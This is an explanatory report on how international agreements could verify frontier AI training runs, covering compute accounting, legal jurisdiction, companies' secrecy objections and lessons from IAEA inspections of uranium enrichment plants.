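# International monitoring of frontier AI development and the protection of company secrets

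## What would be monitored, and whose law would allow it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a small number of companies build them. Proposals for international monitoring would have a body outside these companies, answering to several governments, collect information on how the models are developed and check what the companies declare. No such body exists. Many of the published designs come from researchers who want governments to agree to limit or halt development, and who expect no government to keep to a limit unless it can see that its rivals are doing the same.

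Two recurring obstacles are that an inspector's legal powers stop at national borders and that firms and governments guard the records an inspector would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements on AI, treats this as a question of technical feasibility but acknowledges as a limitation that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit such agreements before technical ones do.

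### How a model comes about, and the traces it leaves

AI developers need computing work (compute), data and algorithms. Engineers write training code, gather an enormous body of text and other material, and run the code over it on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. During this training run, the chips repeatedly adjust a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Afterwards, the company tests the model, trains it further and runs copies of it to answer requests. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses a figure of roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations for training the most powerful models of 2024. Newer models take more.

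Work on this scale is hard to hide completely. Wasil and colleagues list five ways a state can look for it without the other state's consent: satellite and infrared images, estimates of power use, customs records of chip shipments, records of large payments, and informants. There are known ways to evade each of them. A government can put the data centre underground or inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, or use older chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a single analysis in which outsiders could detect a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip), but does not establish how much smaller a site could be and still be detected.

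The rest of the evidence is inside the building or on the company's own systems: logs of which job ran on which chips, traffic between the machines, code, training data, experiment results, and model weights. Satellites can't show any of this, and inspectors can see it only if someone gives them access.

### A ladder of demands

Proposals differ widely in how much of this a developer would have to show. Their demands can be roughly ranked from least to most revealing.

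| Step | Question it answers | What the inspected side has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location and number of chips | Who could train a frontier model, and where? | Sites and chip counts |
| 2. Total compute of a run | Did anyone train something larger than agreed? | Usage logs, power and network readings |
| 3. Proof that a declared run is the real one | Did the chips do the work in the log? | Samples of code, data and weights, at least to a machine that both sides trust |
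| 4. Safety test results | What can the finished model do? | The model itself, or sealed access to it |
| 5. Access to research | Is anyone developing better methods? | Unfinished code, experiment records, staff |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods for the bottom step. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that thinks advanced AI built under present conditions would probably kill everyone. In the simpler method, inspectors visit, count chips and leave cameras behind, which could begin almost immediately. In the other, a chip responds to signals from servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. This method requires no visit and reveals only the chip's general location, but it depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone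 who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

In the second step, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Take an invented site with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In thirty days it has 7.2 million chip-hours, or just over 10^25 operations. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, the remainder is about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of a 10^25 limit. Twenty such sites working together would therefore have enough unexplained computing for the whole run, as would one site over twenty months. Scher and Thiergart accordingly count distributed training, in which many data centres share a single run, among the core difficulties. One remedy they find promising is to link, say, 128 chips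 closely to each other and limit the speed of their connection to everything else. That connection could still carry text answers to users, but not the far larger exchanges that distributed training needs. Inspectors would need physical access for this, but would not need to see the code.

A register can be false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that flows in and out of a cluster of machines. The recording supplies only raw evidence of compute use, which the paper separates from checking whether the declaration is correct and whether the declared work complied with the rules. Someone still has to compare the recording with the declaration, and the obvious way is to re-run a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match the recording.

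A re-run requires much more access, because it needs the code, the data and a snapshot of the weights. The usual proposal is to use a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that such a facility, together with special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres, could make the regulation of large-scale AI development verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". But on both views, the result depends on investment that has yet to happen.

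The first worry with safety tests is that a developer could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes the proposed solution, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. A verifier could use it to confirm that the model weights being tested are the ones in use. This would not improve the tests themselves, and MIRI concedes that as of 2026 AI capabilities were outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

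The reason to want the top step, the most demanding one, is that chip counts miss a lot of research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 operations. That is a ten-thousandth of a 10^25 run, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. This gap is partly offset because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer who wants to be sure still needs big machines.

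Several of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue rely on what researchers write down. They include duties to keep records, full-time auditors inside the company (the American nuclear regulator has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978), and AI software that reads a developer's code and reports only findings relevant to compliance. The software would keep proprietary details from human inspectors, but it would have to work well and be hard to trick, and outsiders would need a way to verify that it ran every time it should have. Scher lists these as open difficulties and acknowledges that some of the 28 mechanisms may look undesirable on closer inspection.

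### What a state may order, and where it may look

Any government can buy satellite pictures. For nearly every other kind of monitoring considered here, it needs either someone's consent or the power to compel cooperation, and the law of jurisdiction determines when it has that power.

*Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman 2007) describes jurisdiction as covering the making of rules, the judging of breaches and enforcement by force. A state may make rules for everyone on its territory and for its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. Under the effects doctrine, it may also regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. Its enforcement powers abroad are more limited. A state may not send its agents to perform a governmental act, such as a legally compelled inspection, on another state's territory without that state's consent.

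The reach of the effects doctrine is uncertain. Its classic authority is the *Lotus* case, which arose from Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. Serdy (2026) observes that the judgment now meets with almost universal disapproval. Oxman writes that most of the controversy concerns economic effects, because economic activity in one state may have effects in many. For AI, the uncertainty may matter less than it seems. A model sold everywhere would give almost every state some argument for regulating it, but none of those arguments would allow a state to send inspectors into a foreign data centre.

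Documents are a harder case than premises, because a government can press a person in its own country to fetch a document from abroad. Whether the law allows this depends on who the person is. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), British fraud investigators wanted material that an American company held in the United States. Its British subsidiary had supplied what it had and said that the rest, if it existed, was with the parent. When officers of the parent came to a meeting in London, the investigators handed one of them a formal notice to produce the material. The court held unanimously that the notice was invalid, but accepted that the same power could compel a British company to produce documents it held overseas. The ruling was based on the wording and purpose of one statute, and Parliament could write a broader one. But the judges presumed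 that British legislation does not apply abroad unless it clearly says so.

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 explicitly requires providers of communication or remote computing services to meet their legal duties to disclose customer records within their "possession, custody, or control," whether the records are inside or outside the United States (*18 U.S.C. § 2713*). The act does not change which companies are subject to American jurisdiction, as the U.S. Department of Justice stresses in *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act*, so it reaches records abroad only through providers that were already subject to American courts.

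Other governments can resist with a blocking statute, a law that forbids firms to give information to foreign authorities without their own government's permission. Oxman traces such laws to anger at American attempts to apply export controls, antitrust rules and securities law to business abroad. China's Data Security Law contains a modern version.

A treaty replaces this conflict with consent, but only among the states that join. It does not bind companies directly, so each member has to pass a law requiring its own firms to keep records, file declarations and admit inspectors. Oxman gives the example of the Convention against Torture, which requires states to make torture an offence in domestic law. Under the draft AI agreement that Scher builds on, each party likewise "prohibits and prevents" the restricted research, but the draft leaves most enforcement details open.

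Domestic law can also fail when a company uses a model only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators. Whether the law covers the model depends on facts such as its training compute and its uses, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has established that the law covers the model. If the model were on the market, users, researchers and competitors would supply some of the evidence.

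### One training run, four states

Suppose a company incorporated in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B. A cloud firm from state C owns the chips. The company sells the finished model in state D.

The company is based in State A, which can search the head office and, if its statutes allow it, order the company to produce code, logs and weights stored on machines in State B. On paper, these powers cover most of the ladder, but A cannot send anyone to B to check whether the machines match the logs.

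Because the building is in State B, that state's officials can enter it, count the chips, read the electricity meter and copy the disks. If the company has encrypted its work, they will have an accurate chip count and a lot of data they can't read, and the people who could explain it are in State A.

State C has jurisdiction over the cloud firm and can order it to hand over contracts, bills and records of how many chips the customer used for how many hours. These would support a decent estimate of total compute. They may be of little use for working out what the chips were computing, since a firm that rents out machines need not hold the keys to its customers' data. If the records are stored in State B and B has a blocking statute, the firm must break the law of either B or C.

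State D's only leverage over the company is access to its market. It can make disclosure a condition of sale, enforce fines against any assets the company keeps in D, and ban the product. If the company chooses to leave the market rather than disclose, D gets no information.

None of the four states could establish alone that the declared run was the real one (step three), because that requires comparing the machines in B with the usage records of C's firm and the code of A's company. Nor could any of them rule out a second run in a fifth state. An agreement among A, B and C would make the comparison possible. If B stayed out, the others could collect documents but could not check them against the chips.

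The example is simplified but plausible. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 per cent of them by number and 48 per cent by investment value. The estimate is rough because it relies on public reports up to late 2024, and projects worth 36 per cent of the total investment had no identifiable operator. Richardson and colleagues also caution that a legal claim over a data centre is not the same as control of it. Whether an order produces any records depends on the state's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments.

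### Who reads a disclosure

This leaves open who gets to see the material. The readers who matter here are rival firms, rival governments and the public, and safeguards that work against one may fail against another.

A duty of secrecy with heavy penalties may well stop an inspector from selling a training method to a competitor, but it is much weaker protection if the rival is the inspector's own government. This could happen, since Scher imagines a verification body with staff from certain signatory countries. The sealed areas on chips have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions soon, but doubted that existing chips would hold out against a well-resourced state. A company worried about another company might accept that risk, but a defence ministry probably would not.

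Some information is a concern only if a government obtains it. The address of a large data centre, for example, is of little use to a competing developer but might be highly valuable to a foreign military. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that any restraint on AI development must be global and verifiable. It says a serious obstacle is that major powers might refuse intrusive verification, and notes that sensitive sites may house data centres or state-run AI research.

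A published test report reaches citizens, competitors and rival governments at once. A report that reassures citizens about a model's hacking ability also shows foreign intelligence services how far the developer has got. Publishing only that the model passed, or that the training run stayed under its limit, would give competitors almost nothing to copy, but a rival government would have little reason to believe it without seeing how the inspectors reached that conclusion.

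## Why AI firms and governments refuse to open their records

Once a developer shows its records to an inspector, it can't undo the disclosure. If a secret leaks to a competitor, a court may punish whoever leaked it, but the competitor will still know it. The developer would carry that risk alone, while everyone, including its competitors, would share the benefits of a working agreement. The leading companies, whose participation matters most to an agreement, also have the most to lose from a leak.

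xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the commercial part of this argument in court. In December 2025 it sued California's attorney general over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A later motion, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, claims that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". Inspectors of a training run would want far more than a summary.

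Governments treat a firm's secrets as part of the country's lead in AI. In September 2026 Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warned that copying by Chinese firms threatened to "close the gap in advancements made by American companies" (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). People who want more oversight share some of this worry. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown but also warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check compliance but warns that careless verification could compromise models, data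 and code.

### What a competitor would gain

A competitor with a copy of the weights could run the model or train it further without repeating the research. The copy loses value as better models appear, probably within months.

Stolen training methods should stay useful for longer than stolen weights, which provide only one model. A competitor can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains until the rest of the field discovers it too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that these algorithmic secrets could let whoever has them train powerful models with fewer resources, and suggests that their security probably gets less attention than that of the weights. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that a leading company might stop such innovations from spreading, although its calculations assume for simplicity that all developers benefit.

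Data may keep its value longest, because a competitor can use it to train one model after another. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), rivals can't buy or easily replicate the data that companies accumulate by serving their users. The paper predicts that reasoning traces, the long intermediate working that a model produces before its answer, will be the most valuable material for a competitor who wants to imitate a model.

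Experiment records would mostly save a competitor time and money by showing which ideas failed. Chip-use logs and test results contain little to copy, but they could show how large the next model will be and how far along it is, which is much less useful to know after the release. Any estimates of how long these records stay useful are guesses, and a company asked to open its records has a reason to overestimate.

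### From the inspector to the competitor

A secret could travel from an inspector to a competitor in four main ways. The most obvious is a leak or theft. An inspectorate holding records from several developers would be a more attractive target than any single developer, and developers have had trouble protecting even their own records. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the theft of internal details from OpenAI in 2023 and the leak of Meta's LLaMA model the same year.

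Inspectors can also leave to work for a rival developer, since any frontier developer would like to hire someone able to judge a frontier training run. A confidentiality agreement may keep former inspectors from taking documents, but they would probably still remember which approaches didn't work.

Company secrets can also get out through published findings, because an inspectorate has to report something. xAI objects to this kind of disclosure in California, where the law requires companies to post their summaries publicly.

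A final reason is collateral inference, which means working out a secret from information disclosed for another purpose. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a series of aggregate reports on chip use, which may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring, or store them and analyse them again when it has better AI.

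### The accusation of September 2026

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. On 8 September 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have sent millions of requests since at least late 2024, some through resellers that hid their customers' locations, and think the Chinese government probably knew.

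China rejected the accusation as "groundless", The Straits Times reported. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard's requests for comment.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Imprecise dating may explain the discrepancy.

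Whoever is right, the dispute makes it harder to persuade either side to accept inspection. American developers would be opening their records to a body with Chinese members soon after their own government accused Chinese firms of copying them. If Beijing believes its own denial, it has just seen American agencies publish a false finding and could expect the same from American inspectors. The two governments did agree later that month to keep talking about AI safety, and Washington proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, which could work without anyone opening their training logs.

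The accusation also slightly weakens the secrecy objection, because the agencies say the Chinese firms got what they wanted by posing as customers, with no inspector involved.

### Why proof of compliance exposes weaknesses

Arms control has had this problem for a long time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other monitors it. With the symbols slightly simplified, the first state keeps to a deal only if

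δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the expected punishment for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitors detect a round that fails. S is the value the deal creates compared with its collapse, so it is also the most the other state can threaten to withdraw. G is the cheating state's gain from having the new weapons compared with being punished, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future.

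Inspections raise τ, which makes the condition easier to meet. But inspectors on a military base see more than the banned weapons, and what they see may help their own government win a war. If it helps enough, that government does better by breaking the deal and attacking. Sometimes any level of access high enough to deter cheating is too high to be safe, so no deal is possible even though both states would gain from one.

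Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War although, according to Coe and Vaynman, it had no weapons programme to hide. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office responsible for concealing weapons, which also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence of guilt.

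A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. An AI developer that had fallen behind might likewise oppose inspections that could reveal this to its investors. Coe and Vaynman's model concerns war, though, and they do not test the analogy to companies, where the danger is copying rather than attack.

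*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies suffer most from the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. A deal needs more inspection when military use is harder to tell from civilian use, and each inspection reveals more when armies and industries use the technology more widely. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they studied, states failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but those uses are narrow enough that states have accepted intensive inspections. Biotechnology is in a worse position, and commercial secrecy was one of the disputes behind the failure of a biological weapons inspection protocol.

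Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone, because states will refuse to disclose algorithms that might reveal other military or commercial systems. Their forecast is about military uses of AI. Enforcing a limit on training compute seems easier, because an inspector has to tell a large run from a small one, whatever the model is for. Daley places large chip clusters somewhere in between. They are big physical installations that draw a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

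### How much checking is enough

Even if both sides accept some inspection, they have to agree on how much. Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) examines this question through the nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. In Daley's summary of the history, instruments have known limits, and politicians determine what counts as "adequate" verification by deciding how much of the remaining risk they can accept.

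They can also exploit the uncertainty. A state can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions in which this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), an earlier article with the same title as Gallagher's book, is harsher and accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties as a fatal flaw so that testing could continue.

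Daley's example is the disagreement of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but inspections were also opportunities to spy. Neither figure followed directly from the science. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records an American suggestion of 20 in 1960.

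The two sides misunderstood as well as distrusted each other. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials left informal talks in 1962, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev often said that more than three would amount to spying, and on 15 July 1963 he withdrew even those, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty signed three weeks later banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

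Daley argues that these problems reinforce each other in the case of AI. A state that fears collateral inference restricts the data it hands over. With less data, the other side is less sure of its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspection, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Using better AI for monitoring can speed up this cycle and could make an agreement less likely, because a system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in the data is also good at finding other secrets there.

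This mechanism is plausible, but no AI agreement exists in which to observe it. The Cold War offers some evidence against it. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first strategic arms limitation agreement possible after a similar American proposal had failed in the 1960s. However, satellites let each side observe the other without asking for access, while Daley's worry applies most directly to tools that extract more from data a state has agreed to hand over.

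His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the inspected side check what an inspectorate collected, kept and passed on. He thinks this could slow the cycle but not stop it, and he concedes that whether it would work for AI computing against a hostile state is still conjecture.

### What a chip log gives away

How much a rival learns depends heavily on the form of the disclosure. Suppose a hypothetical site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the developer uses 40 per cent of that capacity over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

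An hourly log of a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips would have 2,160 entries, or 216 million if it covered each chip separately. A rival could use it to see when the run began, when it stopped after a fault and how quickly the engineers restarted it. If the log also covered the preceding weeks, bursts of activity might show how many trial runs the developer made before committing to the full run. A foreign military could use the same log to estimate how reliable the country's computing is.

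The total does not show any of this directly, but a rival can still learn from it. If the rival already knows the number of chips and the length of the run, it can calculate that the site could have performed at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. Dividing the total by this maximum gives the 40 per cent, which measures how well the developer uses its hardware.

If the developer discloses only that the run exceeded 10^26 operations, the same rival learns only that the total lies between 10^26 and 7.8 × 10^26. But if an inspectorate publishes an updated answer every day, the answer will change from no to yes on day 29. A rival that knows the start date can then calculate that the site performs roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day, and arrive again at the 40 per cent figure. Daley therefore wants designers to test what their systems reveal under repeated questions.

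A single yes-or-no answer is the safest of these disclosures, but a person or machine still has to examine evidence from inside the site to support it.

### Which records the objection covers

The objection to disclosure is strongest for weights, code, training data and reasoning traces, because a competitor can use a copy directly. It is weaker for chip totals, and weaker still for summaries. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the California law as modest on its face, since it asks only for high-level summaries. Julius Hattingh points out in a commentary on the case that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs when xAI was fighting the law. They may have preferred compliance to a lawsuit, but they evidently did not expect the summaries to ruin them. The case continues, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused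 to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

Some secrets get out even without inspections. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that researchers move around so much that important insights rarely stay within one institution or country, but this claim is broad and the paper doesn't quantify it. Publication is also revealing less than it used to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that developers increasingly keep their methods private for commercial reasons.

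The secrets may also be worth less than their owners suggest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more training compute, with only modest contributions from techniques specific to one developer. If so, a competitor that stole those techniques would still need comparable computing power to reach the frontier. But the study also finds that technical improvements matter most below the frontier, where a competitor trying to catch up would be. Methods that reduce the number of chips needed are also most useful to a country that is short of them.

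Software companies once argued against openness in computer security on similar grounds. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) observes that transparency grew anyway and does not seem to have crippled the industry, but leaves open whether the same will happen with AI. AI may differ because a company can publish the design of an encryption system and keep only the key secret, whereas competitors want the design of a training method itself.

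Some kinds of disclosure can still be acceptable. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The version that led to the 1987 treaty, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, used a sensor at a missile plant to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. AI inspectors have no such sensor yet, although researchers have begun small experiments with checks that reveal very little beyond compliance.

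## Inspecting uranium enrichment plants without revealing the centrifuges

International inspectors have worked in uranium enrichment plants for decades, mostly without learning how the machines inside them are built. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, which separates some of the uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the heavier uranium-238. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and one centrifuge enriches it very little, so operators connect many in a cascade. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bombs generally need 90 per cent or more. The same centrifuges can produce either if the operator changes the piping or feeds the product through again.

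A centrifuge design is valuable both to competing firms and to governments that want a bomb. *Brazil as Litmus Test* (Squassoni and Fite, 2005) describes how the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which inspects the plants, hires inspectors from many countries, including some whose companies sell enrichment services.

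Inspectors' right of entry comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. A state that joins without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors. The plant's operator gives its records and design information to a national authority, which forwards them to the IAEA. The treaty settled jurisdiction, but it took much longer to agree on how much inspectors could see inside a centrifuge plant.

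### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official describes an early attempt to inspect the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo. The operators refused to let in the inspectors he sent. The inspector he names, Ken Sanders, came from the US Department of Energy, which had its own centrifuge programme. The official says the inspectors could stay outside, but the agency then could not give any assurance that the plant wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

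Disagreements like this had held up a standard inspection method for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), a study of American, British and German government papers. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began negotiating one with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel, who led the American delegation, records in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (1983) that the talks took two and a half years.

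Operators feared that a trained visitor could learn from the machines, their layout or the instruments showing how they ran. The British, Dutch and West Germans enriched uranium as partners, but Walker found that they struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981 the British and West Germans worried that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the enrichment plant at Almelo, which would have exposed technology that all three had an interest in protecting.

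In 1983 the negotiators agreed to give inspectors limited access to the centrifuge halls. The Belfer Center's *The Past, Present, and Future Development of International Safeguards*, which summarises a talk by Walker, attributes this largely to political compromise, although the project was meant to be a technical forum. The governments never agreed on whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities, but they did agree on what inspectors would do. All six, including the two with nuclear weapons, promised to accept the same method at their own centrifuge plants. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* stresses that the method should apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment meant that no operator gained a commercial advantage by being less open than the others.

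### What inspectors may do in the hall

The method is called limited frequency unannounced access. According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), inspectors typically make 4 to 14 unannounced visits a year, at times the country cannot predict. They ask to enter the centrifuge hall within two hours of notifying the national authority, though some countries don't allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

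Once inside, the inspectors look at the pipes. To make bomb material, an operator might connect cascades in series, so that one enriches the product of another, or add equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium where there should be no such equipment. Inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs to see whether anyone has changed it. They can also hold a radiation detector against a pipe to measure the enrichment of the gas inside. The 1983 approach called for a pass-or-fail test of whether enrichment was below 20 per cent. Since 1996 the agency has also wiped surfaces to check for traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

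The rules keep sensitive information away from the inspectors wherever possible. The reference photographs usually stay at the plant in a locked container that the IAEA and the national authority have both sealed. Operators generally don't allow video cameras in the halls and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA "DOES NOT NEED" to check the internal details of rotors, bearings, scoops and housings.

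The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) advises operators to plan fixed inspection routes that let inspectors see the necessary piping but not the secret equipment. It advises them to consider curtains and covers only if keeping inspectors out of a location would not protect the secret well enough. In states that have accepted an additional protocol to their safeguards agreement, operators can also ask for managed access, a right that chemical plants have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Operators have to say in advance what they want to conceal and why. If they conceal too much for the inspectors to do their job, the dispute can go to the IAEA's governing board.

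### Weighing what goes in and out

Most of the checking happens outside the hall and concerns the uranium rather than the machines. Cylinders of natural uranium arrive as feed. They leave as enriched product or as tails, the depleted remainder. The centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium, so

F = P + W and x_F F = x_P P + x_W W,

where F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of uranium at 0.71 per cent and declares 10 tonnes of product at 4.4 per cent and 90 tonnes of tails at 0.3 per cent. The feed contained 710 kilograms of uranium-235, and the product and tails contain 440 and 270, so the account balances. An inspector can check all of this without knowing anything about the centrifuges.

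A real plant also has stocks at the start and end of each period and some uranium stuck in its pipes. The agency calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

and asks whether measurement error could explain the result. Its goal is to detect a diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched or natural uranium within a year, or 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium within a month. In the example, 75 kilograms is the uranium-235 in about 1.7 tonnes of product. If the unexplained amount approaches 75 kilograms, inspectors may measure cylinders again and look for uranium left in the equipment. If it stays that high, the agency may declare an anomaly and inform its board.

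The method is harder to apply at larger plants. A plant a hundred times larger than the one in the example would handle 71,000 kilograms of uranium-235, and 75 kilograms would be about 0.1 per cent of that. Inspectors' portable scales are accurate only to within 1 to 5 per cent, while the operator's scales should be accurate to within about 0.01 per cent. The agency therefore often relies on the operator's scales, after testing them with reference weights that it keeps under seal.

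Inspectors measure only some of the uranium. Under its guidance, the IAEA aims to have all shipments and receipts available for checking and to verify at least a fifth of the flow, chosen at random. Under one arrangement, the operator records each cylinder movement in an electronic mailbox, cannot withdraw the entry, and keeps the cylinder in place for an agreed time. An inspector may arrive at short notice during that time and ask to measure the cylinder, so the operator risks being caught making a false entry even if most entries go unchecked.

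But the account covers only uranium that inspectors know about. If an operator secretly brought in extra feed, enriched it and shipped it out, the declared uranium would still balance. Inspectors visit the hall partly to catch this. Squassoni and Fite report another criticism: the agency does not check how much each centrifuge can enrich. An operator could understate the plant's capacity and use the rest for undeclared production. At some plants the agency compares declared production with the plant's designed capacity, which helps if the design figure is accurate.

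### The screens at Resende

Brazil tested the limits of this compromise in 2004, while preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. A state company owned the plant and the Brazilian navy had designed the centrifuges. Eduardo Campos, the science minister, claimed that an electromagnetic device made the centrifuges 30 per cent more efficient, according to MercoPress' *Nuclear plant inspectors in Brazil* (2004). Brazil said that using two magnetic bearings instead of one gave it a commercial advantage. Some critics replied that Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, had tried that design and abandoned it as inefficient, but outsiders could not tell who was right because of the secrecy.

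Arms Control Today's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* reports that Brazilian officials stopped IAEA inspectors from viewing many of the centrifuge components during an April 2004 visit. Walls and coverings hid some of the equipment. The agency wanted to see more of it to make sure that nobody was diverting uranium. Short notice of inspections makes cheating harder to hide, but Brazil reportedly worried that two hours' notice would not leave enough time to cover the secret parts before each visit.

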